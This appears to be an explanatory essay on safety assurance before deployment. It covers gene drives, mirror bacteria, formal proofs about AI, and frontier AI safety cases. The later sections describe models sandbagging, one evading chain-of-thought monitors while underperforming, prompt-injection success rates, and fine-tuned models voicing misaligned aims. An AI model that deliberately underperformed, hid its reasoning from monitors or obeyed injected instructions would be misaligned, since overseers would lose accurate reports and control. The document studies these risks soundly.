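If one copy in 1,000 carries the drive at first, about 64 per cent do after ten generations, which takes malaria mosquitoes roughly a year. An ordinary gene would still be at one in 1,000. Real drives spread more slowly, and a drive that sterilises females harms some of its carriers, but the drive still becomes more common over the generations, so a trial that starts small will grow.

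In 2018, Charleston Noble, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues modelled the spread of gene drives that alter a population without destroying it. In their model, releasing a few animals was often enough for a drive to invade the local population and then others connected to it by very little migration, even if resistance eventually stopped the drive from taking over completely. They concluded that a drive could spread beyond a supposedly contained field trial, and that self-spreading drives best suit purposes such as malaria control, where people want to affect every wild population.

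Staged release depends on being able to stop between stages, as a robotaxi operator can. A regulator who disliked the results of a gene-drive trial could halt further releases, but the mosquitoes already released would keep breeding. Some drives are designed to stop working after a number of generations, and holding the trial on an isolated island gives some protection. A second drive could in theory overwrite the first, but it would have to spread just as widely and would leave its own modification behind. Mosquitoes might also evolve resistance that stops the drive, but engineers try to prevent this because it would stop the drive from controlling malaria.

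Researchers therefore have to gather most of the evidence before the first open release, as they do for weed-eating insects, but the question here is harder. A *doublesex* drive should stay within mosquitoes that interbreed, so its direct target is reasonably predictable. The main ecological doubt is how food webs would respond if a common insect became scarce. Target Malaria's researchers say that environmental studies suggest these mosquitoes are not essential to other species. They may well be right, but cage experiments cannot confirm it. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, so delay is hardly the cautious choice it might be elsewhere.

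No one had released gene-drive mosquitoes by 2026, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. Target Malaria hopes to start field trials in an African country by 2030. It is studying a line in Uganda that produces mostly males but has no gene drive. Burkina Faso suspended Target Malaria's work in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety, limited impact and scientific sovereignty, although the modified mosquitoes released there had no gene drive either. The Citizen's *Tanzania scientists develop gene-drive mosquito technology in major malaria breakthrough* (2026) reports that a separate project in Tanzania has developed mosquitoes meant to block the malaria parasite and survive, and that the project's director presented the work at a conference in June 2026.

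Mosquitoes can cross borders, so one country's approval of a release may commit its neighbours. The main international forum is the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity, whose members agreed in 2016 that earlier precautionary wording on synthetic biology could also apply to gene drives, in a text quoted by the campaign organisation ETC Group (2016). Campaigners wanted a moratorium at the next conference, in 2018, but did not get one, as Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges in *Conflict of interest policy and caution on gene drives at UN biodiversity talks* (2018). The members instead called for a risk assessment of each proposed release and, where appropriate, the consent of the communities affected. Their 2026 conference in Yerevan adopted further decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*.

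### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth mostly uses only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by RAND, estimates that this could become possible in 10 to 30 years.

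In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would pose no extraordinary danger. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal. They changed their minds while working on a 299-page technical assessment.

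Their argument starts from the fact that living things recognise one another largely by molecular shape. Immune systems detect bacteria this way, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria also need molecules that fit. A mirror bacterium might therefore grow inside people, animals and plants without provoking an adequate defence, and persist in soil and water with few natural enemies. If it were hardy enough to spread, nobody could get it back. The group would apply the restriction even to bacteria with built-in safeguards, since these could fail or be removed.

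It is uncertain how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be. The scientists themselves accept that it would start at a disadvantage because it would find fewer nutrients it could use. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news, quotes no direct observation of such an organism but reports British government advisers as saying that the reversed structure that hides a bacterium from immune defences might also hinder it from infecting ordinary cells. The case for danger extrapolates from mirror molecules and ordinary microbes to an organism nobody has observed. If complex systems cannot be understood from their parts, both confident predictions of disaster and confident reassurance warrant caution.

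The uncertainty is not a reason to go ahead, though. Weed researchers can test an insect in a cage because they know roughly what insects do and an escape would at worst harm some plants. To test a whole mirror bacterium, researchers would first have to make one, and the test would be safe only if the laboratory never leaked. They can study how immune systems respond to separate mirror molecules without taking that risk. Such work could weaken or strengthen the argument, but it probably could not establish that the complete organism was safe.

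The proposal is persuasive because it would sacrifice so little. Mirror molecules may be useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, and the group does not want to stop that work. Forgoing mirror bacteria would mean losing some scientific knowledge and perhaps some convenience in manufacturing, whereas without gene drives we may lose a way to prevent malaria. Some researchers still worry that restrictions will cover useful chemistry, and *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports broad agreement on the goal but difficulty deciding which research to restrict.

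International bodies have mostly sided with the group. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium in 2025. According to kz24.news, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that self-replicating mirror cells could in some scenarios spread past natural barriers, and specialists met in Singapore that September to discuss regulation. Third World Network, a campaign organisation, reports that an expert group under the biodiversity convention named artificial cells among five priority topics. These bodies can advise governments but cannot forbid anything, and the United States has never joined the convention.

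RAND published a prevention strategy in July 2026, summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. RAND rejects the usual approach of regulating a technology as evidence comes in, because there may be few warning signs and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. It recommends that the United States and China cooperate early and share risk assessments openly, since a ban that only allies observed would leave the danger in place. It also expects that some scientists may try to create mirror life anyway, because they doubt the danger or believe they can control it.

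## Mathematical proof of safety

Programmers can study a program without running it, whereas a mirror bacterium has to be made before anyone can test it. If they prove that a program never does a certain thing, the proof covers every possible input, including inputs that a test of flight software might not reach in thousands of years. Several computer scientists have argued that mathematics rules out such proofs for advanced AI, but the theorem they mainly rely on, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, supports a much weaker conclusion.

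### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns questions about what programs do, such as whether a program ever outputs a zero. If the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no method can answer it correctly for every program. Computer scientists call these questions undecidable. The theorem doesn't cover questions about how a program is written, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, which anyone can answer by counting.

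The proof builds on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936, that no method can predict for every program whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts, so the method would be wrong about that program.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extend this to harm. They take any program T with any input I and write a new program with two steps:

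1. Run T on I.
2. Do something that harms people.

T is cut off from the outside world, so only the second step can hurt anyone, and the new program reaches that step only if T stops. A method that could recognise every harmful program would therefore also reveal whether T stops, which Turing showed to be impossible in general. To prove Rice's theorem, replace the harmful step with a program that has whatever property is in question. (The argument needs a small adjustment if a program that runs for ever already has the property.)

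The theorem allows a checker that is always right when it labels a program "safe", as long as it can sometimes return "unknown". Compilers for many programming languages already work this way, rejecting any program they cannot show to be free of certain errors, including some that would have run correctly. A regulator who wants evidence before deployment could accept such false rejections, because the developer can rewrite a rejected program in a form that is easier to verify.

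### From undecidable to uncontrollable

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. Undecidability alone does not imply this, since it applies to the set of all programs and a superintelligence would be one program. They therefore also assume that a superintelligence would have to be able to simulate any other program, with the state of the world as its input. They acknowledge that engineers verify restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be restricted in this way. They concede that approximate checks remain possible, with an error rate that might be made arbitrarily small but never zero.

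*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), argues that engineers work with particular programs, so they don't need a method that works for every program. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Engineers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and even the ability to run them would not make it unpredictable in principle. People can carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they still mostly choose what to do for reasons. CSER accepts that complex AI may still be very hard to predict in practice.

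CSER is right that a theorem about all programs does not settle whether a particular program is safe or whether anyone can prove that it is. In its reply, CSER neither shows nor claims to show that anyone can build a very capable AI in a form that allows such a proof.

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues on broader grounds that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He criticizes safety researchers for assuming their problem has a solution, whereas computer scientists normally check first that a problem does not belong to a class known to be unsolvable. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He thinks people could make such a system safer but never completely safe, and that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. A journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), keeps this conclusion.

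Yampolskiy studies the worst case because a solution to it would also cover the easier ones, but failure in the worst case would show nothing about the easier cases. He agrees, for example, that programmers can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. Requiring researchers to show that the problem is solvable before they work on it also seems too strict, since they may find out only by working on it.

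### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system decides which programs may use which parts of the computer's memory. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed a proof that the code of a small kernel called seL4 does what its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or more than 20 for each line of C, and a program called Isabelle checked every step.

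The seL4 team described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what each operation should achieve, a more detailed specification of how, and the C code itself. They then proved that the C code could do only what the detailed specification allowed, and that the detailed specification allowed only what the abstract one did. Any behavior that the abstract specification rules out is therefore also impossible for the code. Researchers later used this result to prove that a program running on seL4 cannot alter memory it has no permission to alter.

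Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof took about 20, including roughly nine spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Testing had found 16 faults in the C code before the proof began, and the proof exposed another 144. None of the 144 was a deep design flaw, but any could have made the kernel misbehave.

The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. In 2013 researchers removed the assumption about the compiler for one type of processor by checking the finished machine code against the C code. The proofs still assume that the hardware works correctly. In some memory chips, for example, an attacker can change stored data by reading neighbouring cells very rapidly, and a proof about code cannot prevent that. The proofs also do not cover secrets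 that leak through timing, as they can through the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre, made public in 2018.

The seL4 kernel is also relevant to the argument about superintelligence, because it shows that an AI's ability to run any program does not put every useful safety property beyond proof. seL4 itself runs arbitrary programs, and its guarantee holds even if they are unexamined or malicious. The proof does not depend on predicting what the programs will do, because the kernel limits what they can reach. In an American defence research project, professional hackers started with full control of one section of the software on an uncrewed helicopter, and seL4 kept them out of the rest.

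A proof about access is much narrower than a proof of safety. The kernel does not prevent a program with permission to send e-mail from sending a harmful message. Engineers can exactly define permission to write to a block of memory, but nobody has an equally exact definition of harm.

### AI built to be checked

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that nobody can verify arbitrary AI models and concludes that developers should build models from parts already proved to behave as intended. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations and then stops, so if its input is L bits long, someone could in principle check all 2^L inputs. This is infeasible in practice, because even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which allows about 10²³⁶ different pictures.

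Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a less demanding method, in which a judging program examines each output as the network produces it and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This resembles the outside checks that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Melo and colleagues accept that the main difficulty is defining what the judging program should allow.

Agents create a further problem because they run a model repeatedly and feed its results back to it. Each run may stop while the loop never does, so the judging program might never receive a final output. Melo and colleagues propose forcing every agent to halt after a set number of steps. This limit makes a complete check possible in principle, though an agent can do a lot of harm in a few unchecked steps.

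In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that limiting AI to finite machines that always halt does not solve the problem of verifying alignment. He agrees that exhaustive search could check any one fixed, finite system, but points out that the search may take impossibly long. Chess, for example, is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many to work through. He adds that a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules out any method for establishing a property for every possible finite machine.

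His main new result is that, under certain conditions, no general method can tell whether a self-rewriting system that is safe now will remain safe after its next rewrite. He proves this by applying Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe. This matters because developers often retrain their models, and a proof about one version does not automatically apply to the next.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have its future safety certified, but this does not follow. A program that forever rewrites itself back and forth between two versions, both of which its developers have proved safe, never stops changing and never becomes unsafe. More usefully, developers could let a system adopt a new version only when a checker accepts a proof that it is safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a loss of generality, and they may well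 make a system less capable, but how much less is a practical question that cannot be settled by his theorem.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that verifying safety belongs to a class of problems widely believed to have no fast general solution. This claim also concerns the hardest cases, and the formal check of the paper's theorems was unfinished. Such results are a good reason not to promise a universal safety checker, but they do not show that developers cannot verify a system they designed to be checked.

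### Systems that can be known only by running them

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed another limit in the 1980s. He called a process computationally irreducible if no calculation can find its outcome in appreciably fewer steps than the process takes. His standard examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that all update at the same time. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Under Rule 30, one of the 256 possible rules, a single black cell grows into a pattern whose central column looks random, and nobody has found a shortcut for predicting that column. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so some questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable.

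Running a complex system is different from deploying it, so irreducibility does not imply that nobody can know what the system will do before deployment. A researcher can run Rule 30 for a million steps on a computer, with nothing at stake, and record the result. Irreducibility means only that no method can produce that result much faster than running every step. With traffic or financial markets, the greater obstacle is that nobody knows the exact rules or starting point, so a simulation may diverge from the real system.

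Broad features may also be predictable when details are not. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped the cells of each automaton into blocks and looked for a simpler rule that would predict the blocks without tracking every cell. They found one for 240 of the 256 automata, including Rule 110 but not Rule 30. Similarly, physicists could predict roughly how many cars on the ring would cause a jam without predicting which driver would brake first.

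Predicting a system's broad features helps with safety only if the danger shows up in those features, as a traffic jam does. The harm from an AI agent may depend on a single command among millions, and an accurate forecast of the agent's average behaviour would then give little protection.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, sets out the most ambitious plan for proving AI safe. It argues that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out, so developers of powerful systems should have to supply a positive safety case with a quantitative guarantee. The paper draws a comparison with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent a decade. This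 is better evidence for the value of understanding a system than for the need for proof, since bridge engineers also rely on generous margins for error.

Their proposal has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure about.
- The safety specification states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable.
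- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes, or that the probability of a violation stays below a stated limit.

For a driverless car, the specification might be a ranked set of rules about collisions and traffic law. The world model would cover the car's other components, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. While the car drove, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still held. If they did not, a simpler backup system with fewer guarantees would take over.

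The verifier can check each plan the AI proposes without explaining how the AI works, which avoids much of the difficulty of proving things about large neural networks. If all three parts were sound, the guarantee would cover situations that nobody had thought to test, as long as the world model included them.

The specification may be the hardest part to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" has disputed borderline cases, and that whether a piece of advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world. Developers can substitute something measurable, but a system that optimises strongly for a substitute tends to find cases where meeting it does not achieve the real aim. Proving that the system meets its specification would not reveal this mistake. The flight software of the Boeing 737 MAX met its requirements, so a proof of this would have been valid, but the aircraft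 would have been just as dangerous.

### The model and the world

A proof of this kind applies to the world model, which may differ from the real world. Critics doubt that anyone could write a model of people, economies and ecosystems accurate enough for the proof to be of much use. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws alone.

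They offer three replies. One is that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. In their simple example, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this comes to 99 per cent after 10,000 steps but only 37 per cent after a million. The formula also shows how much a proof depends on other evidence. Suppose that an AI takes one step a second and has to meet the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. ε would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹³, and testing the model against reality could not establish such a figure, for the same reasons that testing the software itself could not. Where probabilities are unavailable, a model can instead list everything that people might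 do, and the plan must be safe in every case. This is more cautious, but if the list is long enough, hardly any useful plan will pass.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world. If such an AI is possible, they say, then so is a good enough model. This reply is less convincing, because a verifier needs a model that is accurate along every route, while someone planning an attack needs to understand only one route well enough for it to work and can adjust along the way. The AI's own model might also be in a form that no person could read or audit.

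Proponents of mathematical proof reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair point, since tests of driverless cars assume that tomorrow's traffic will resemble today's, but nobody has to write that assumption down. Critics can challenge an explicit model before deployment. Its assumptions may still be false, though, and calling a safety certificate a "proof" may discourage people from challenging them. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft discouraged scrutiny in a similar way, although it used much less mathematics.

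The plan is most persuasive for narrow devices, because engineers can model them far better than society and their specifications are short enough for people to read and debate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also want proofs about hardware, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of chips.

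### What people have proved so far

Proofs about neural networks themselves are possible but limited. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 small networks designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that, within certain ranges of speed and distance, a network would never indicate that the way was clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Each network had 300 units that are either on or off for a given input. Once every unit's setting is fixed, the network is a linear formula that a computer can check easily, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The method ruled out large groups of combinations at once.

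Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of adjustable numbers. They usually try to prove that no sufficiently small change to a particular picture will alter the label the network gives it. To do this, they calculate the range of values each layer can produce, and divide the problem into smaller cases if the range is too wide to settle the question. Each proof covers only one picture and does not establish that the original label was right. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that the guarantee can also fail because computers round numbers. They found small changes that altered some networks' labels even though a verifier had ruled this out.

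Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and researchers have proved results only about very small networks of the same general type. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for networks they had trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The main obstacle to going further may be specification rather than size, because nobody has defined a helpful and harmless answer to any question a person might ask as exactly as "picks the largest number" defines that task.

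The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed along the lines of the 2024 proposal. Under its original plan, experts would use AI to help them write world models and specifications. Another AI would then propose solutions to practical problems, such as balancing an electricity grid, and a "gatekeeper" would approve only those that came with a valid proof. An electricity grid is a sensible choice because engineers already have good mathematical models of it. Success there would be valuable but would provide limited evidence about a general-purpose assistant, whose surroundings include everything its users might do.

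AI has also begun to reduce the human work that proofs require. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and by 2026 AI systems were writing checked proofs of new mathematical results. Nobody has to trust or even understand the AI that wrote such a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check the proof. If AI could do in weeks what took the seL4 team 20 person-years, developers could verify much more of the ordinary software that confines and monitors AI models.

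Even when proofs are easy to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. A proof checker rejects invalid arguments, but it accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement, and an AI trained to produce accepted proofs has an incentive to exploit a carelessly written specification. People therefore have to read the specification and decide whether it expresses what they want. They also have to judge whether the world model is accurate, which requires observations of the world that proofs cannot supply.

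## Frontier AI models and the case made before release

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. Its developer cannot prove that it will never help a criminal or deceive a user, partly because nobody has defined either precisely enough for a proof. Developers instead test each model before release and publish a document explaining why they think the results justify release. Until recently, these documents relied mostly on inability arguments, in which the developer claims that a model is safe from causing a particular harm because it is not capable of causing it.

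### A safety case for cyberattacks

In 2024 researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, published a template that developers could use to argue that a model is too weak at hacking to add unacceptable risk. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) starts with a broad claim and breaks it down step by step into narrower ones, until each can be tested against evidence.

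The broadest claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. The template develops only the argument about cyberattacks and leaves biological weapons, loss of control and other dangers to separate cases. Someone also has to show that the list of dangers is complete and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans and colleagues do not define "unacceptable" with a number because they think nobody can yet measure such risks reliably, so two readers could accept all the evidence and still disagree about the conclusion.

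The cyber claim is divided into familiar attacks and new kinds of attack. For familiar attacks, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the next tier, "cybersecurity apprentice".

The developer can concentrate on the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning is more reliable for people than for models, whose skills are uneven. A model might be useless to a beginner and still save an expert weeks of tedious work. Goemans and colleagues concede that the template needs extending to cover attacks that become larger or more frequent without becoming more skilled.

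Testers cannot have a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, exercises that should predict success in a real attack. Here the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a vulnerable computer system. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. Testers set the pass marks by measuring how well novices and apprentices do on the same challenges with only internet search to help. But these volunteers may try less hard than criminals, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly.

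The developer then runs tests in which the model works as an agent with its own tools, and others in which testers measure how much it improves people's performance. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. The developer therefore has to show that the testers tried different prompts, gave the model suitable tools and trained it on worked examples until further effort barely raised the score.

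A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the model on correct solutions should make sandbagging harder to keep up, but this training can fail if the examples are poor or do not suit the model.

Novel attacks need different treatment because nobody can list them. The developer addresses them with monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the model offline. These precautions are sensible, but they are not evidence that the model cannot carry out a new kind of attack. As Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, harm could occur before anyone responds, and a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a popular product. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot withdraw it.

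The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions attach probabilities. If a case needs ten independent claims and the developer is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60 per cent. The model might still be safe if one claim failed, but the case would no longer establish that.

### Why inability arguments lapse

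Goemans and colleagues suggested taking some of the challenges from Cybench, a public collection of 40. When its creators released it in 2024, the best model solved 17.5 per cent of the challenges without hints. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's safety documents, reports that the company's Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100 per cent in early 2026. The later test allowed 30 attempts at each challenge, so the two results are not directly comparable, but an attacker can usually make repeated attempts too. Anthropic concluded that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression".

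A developer could have filled in the template reasonably well in 2024. By early 2026, results from the same tests contradicted the claim of inability, and the tests were too easy to measure how far the model had passed the threshold. An inability argument can fail even if the model has not changed, because somebody may build better tools for it after release. Developers usually set the threshold well below the dangerous level as a precaution, which gives them more time but does not stop capabilities from rising.

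Harder tests can extend the argument, but somebody has to build them before the next model arrives. The newsletter thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out the next danger level for automated AI research, and relied on a survey of its employees instead. Employees who use a model every day know a lot about what it can do, but they work for the company that wants to release it. As of July, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, tests of models' ability to work autonomously were still saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative.

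Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer needs another argument. The developer can argue control, meaning that safeguards around the model would stop it from causing harm even if it or its user tried, or trustworthiness, meaning that the model could cause harm but reliably does not. A fourth possibility, proposed by Joshua Clymer and colleagues in 2024, is to defer to AI advisers, but the developer must then show that the advisers are trustworthy.

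It is harder to show that a model will refuse to cause harm, or that controls will stop it, than to show that it is unable to cause harm. If a model cannot write a working attack in a well-run test, it probably cannot write one elsewhere, but a model that declines in a test may still write one for a different user, in another language or after three hours of work. Controls are similarly hard to test, because the testers have to be at least as inventive as the attackers.

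### What developers claimed in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Their safety documents combine all three main kinds of argument.

| Model and danger | Developer's claim | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, novel chemical or biological weapons | It has weaknesses that keep it below the threshold | Inability |
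| Opus 5.5, known chemical or biological weapons | It may be able to help, so it has extra safeguards | Control |
| Opus 5.5, automated AI research | It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers | Inability |
| Opus 5.5, catastrophic misalignment | The risk is low | Mostly trustworthiness and control |
| Astra, cyberattacks | It has reached the "Critical" level, so it has stronger protections | Control |
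| Astra, misaligned behaviour | It is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and monitors watch it | Trustworthiness and control |

Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's scheme. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore cannot use the 2024 template for Astra.

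Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 still uses inability arguments for the highest thresholds. On novel weapons, it reports that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, below the threshold. This is a positive reason to expect safety, because it identifies what the model cannot do. The argument will stop holding when a later model overcomes those weaknesses. Anthropic also discloses that when testers removed the extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests for computer work less often than any other model they evaluated.

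For misalignment, the card refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the month before. The *Risk Report* makes its argument in eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less severe kinds of misalignment. This is recognisably a safety case, and a much more developed one than anything the industry published in 2024.

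Anthropic's claim that unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four arguments taken together. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and given its tests of the current ones, but only "somewhat unlikely" given two kinds of evidence about training. Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Separately written flight programs, for example, give little protection if they contain the same mistakes. Experience with earlier models is only partly independent of current tests, because Anthropic judged the earlier models by similar tests.

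METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before release, using five tasks and ten business days of remote access. It assessed whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's own research, but did not assess alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The independent evidence therefore supports one of Anthropic's inability arguments, while the argument about misalignment rests mostly on Anthropic's own evidence.

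OpenAI's claims for Astra are mostly comparisons with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is good evidence of improvement, but an improved model may still not be safe enough. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes the stronger objection that tests on everyday tasks cannot support general claims about alignment. Such tests are a sensible way to measure common faults but provide weak evidence about rare ones. Even if no task had produced a flag, the 3/n rule would have put the upper limit on the failure rate at one in 18,000 tasks, and a popular service handles far more than 18,000 tasks a day.

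A model can resist nearly all prompt injections and still be vulnerable to an attacker who makes many attempts. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 500 would still have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

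OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and Astra is better at controlling that reasoning. When testers told it to underperform in evaluations, it did so undetected. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Even so, they weaken the control argument, which matters more now that the inability argument is lost. Six days after release, OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

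### Abilities that appear suddenly

Pre-release tests would be easier to plan if developers knew which abilities to expect. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of "emergent abilities", which smaller language models lacked and larger ones had. On some tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, models performed near chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities appeared in the same way, developers would learn little about the next model by testing the current one.

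Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came largely from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each symbol of an answer right with probability p, and an answer of L symbols counts only if all of them are right. Then:

chance of a correct answer ≈ p^L

Suppose a model has probability p of getting each symbol right, and a ten-symbol answer scores only if every symbol is right. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the score from 0.1 to 3 per cent, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts the score to 35 per cent. Steady improvement in the underlying skill can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. When they gave partial credit for near misses in arithmetic, the improvement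 looked smooth.

In 2024, however, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their average prediction error fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. Both views have merit, but safety does not depend much on which is right. A cyberattack that needs ten successful steps in a row fails if any one of them fails, so the danger can rise abruptly while the skill rises steadily. Schaeffer's work implies that testers should measure the separate steps, because progress on those gives earlier warning. Anthropic still listed sudden change with scale among the limitations of its August 2026 risk assessment.

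### Narrow training with broad effects

Tests can also miss a side effect that appears in behaviour unrelated to what developers changed. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and did not mention them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. The researchers asked the trained model ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions the trained model's rate was about 6 per cent.

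The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When they changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a security class, the trained model answered normally, so insecure code alone did not cause the misalignment. The misaligned model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user, not just a habit of writing bad code.

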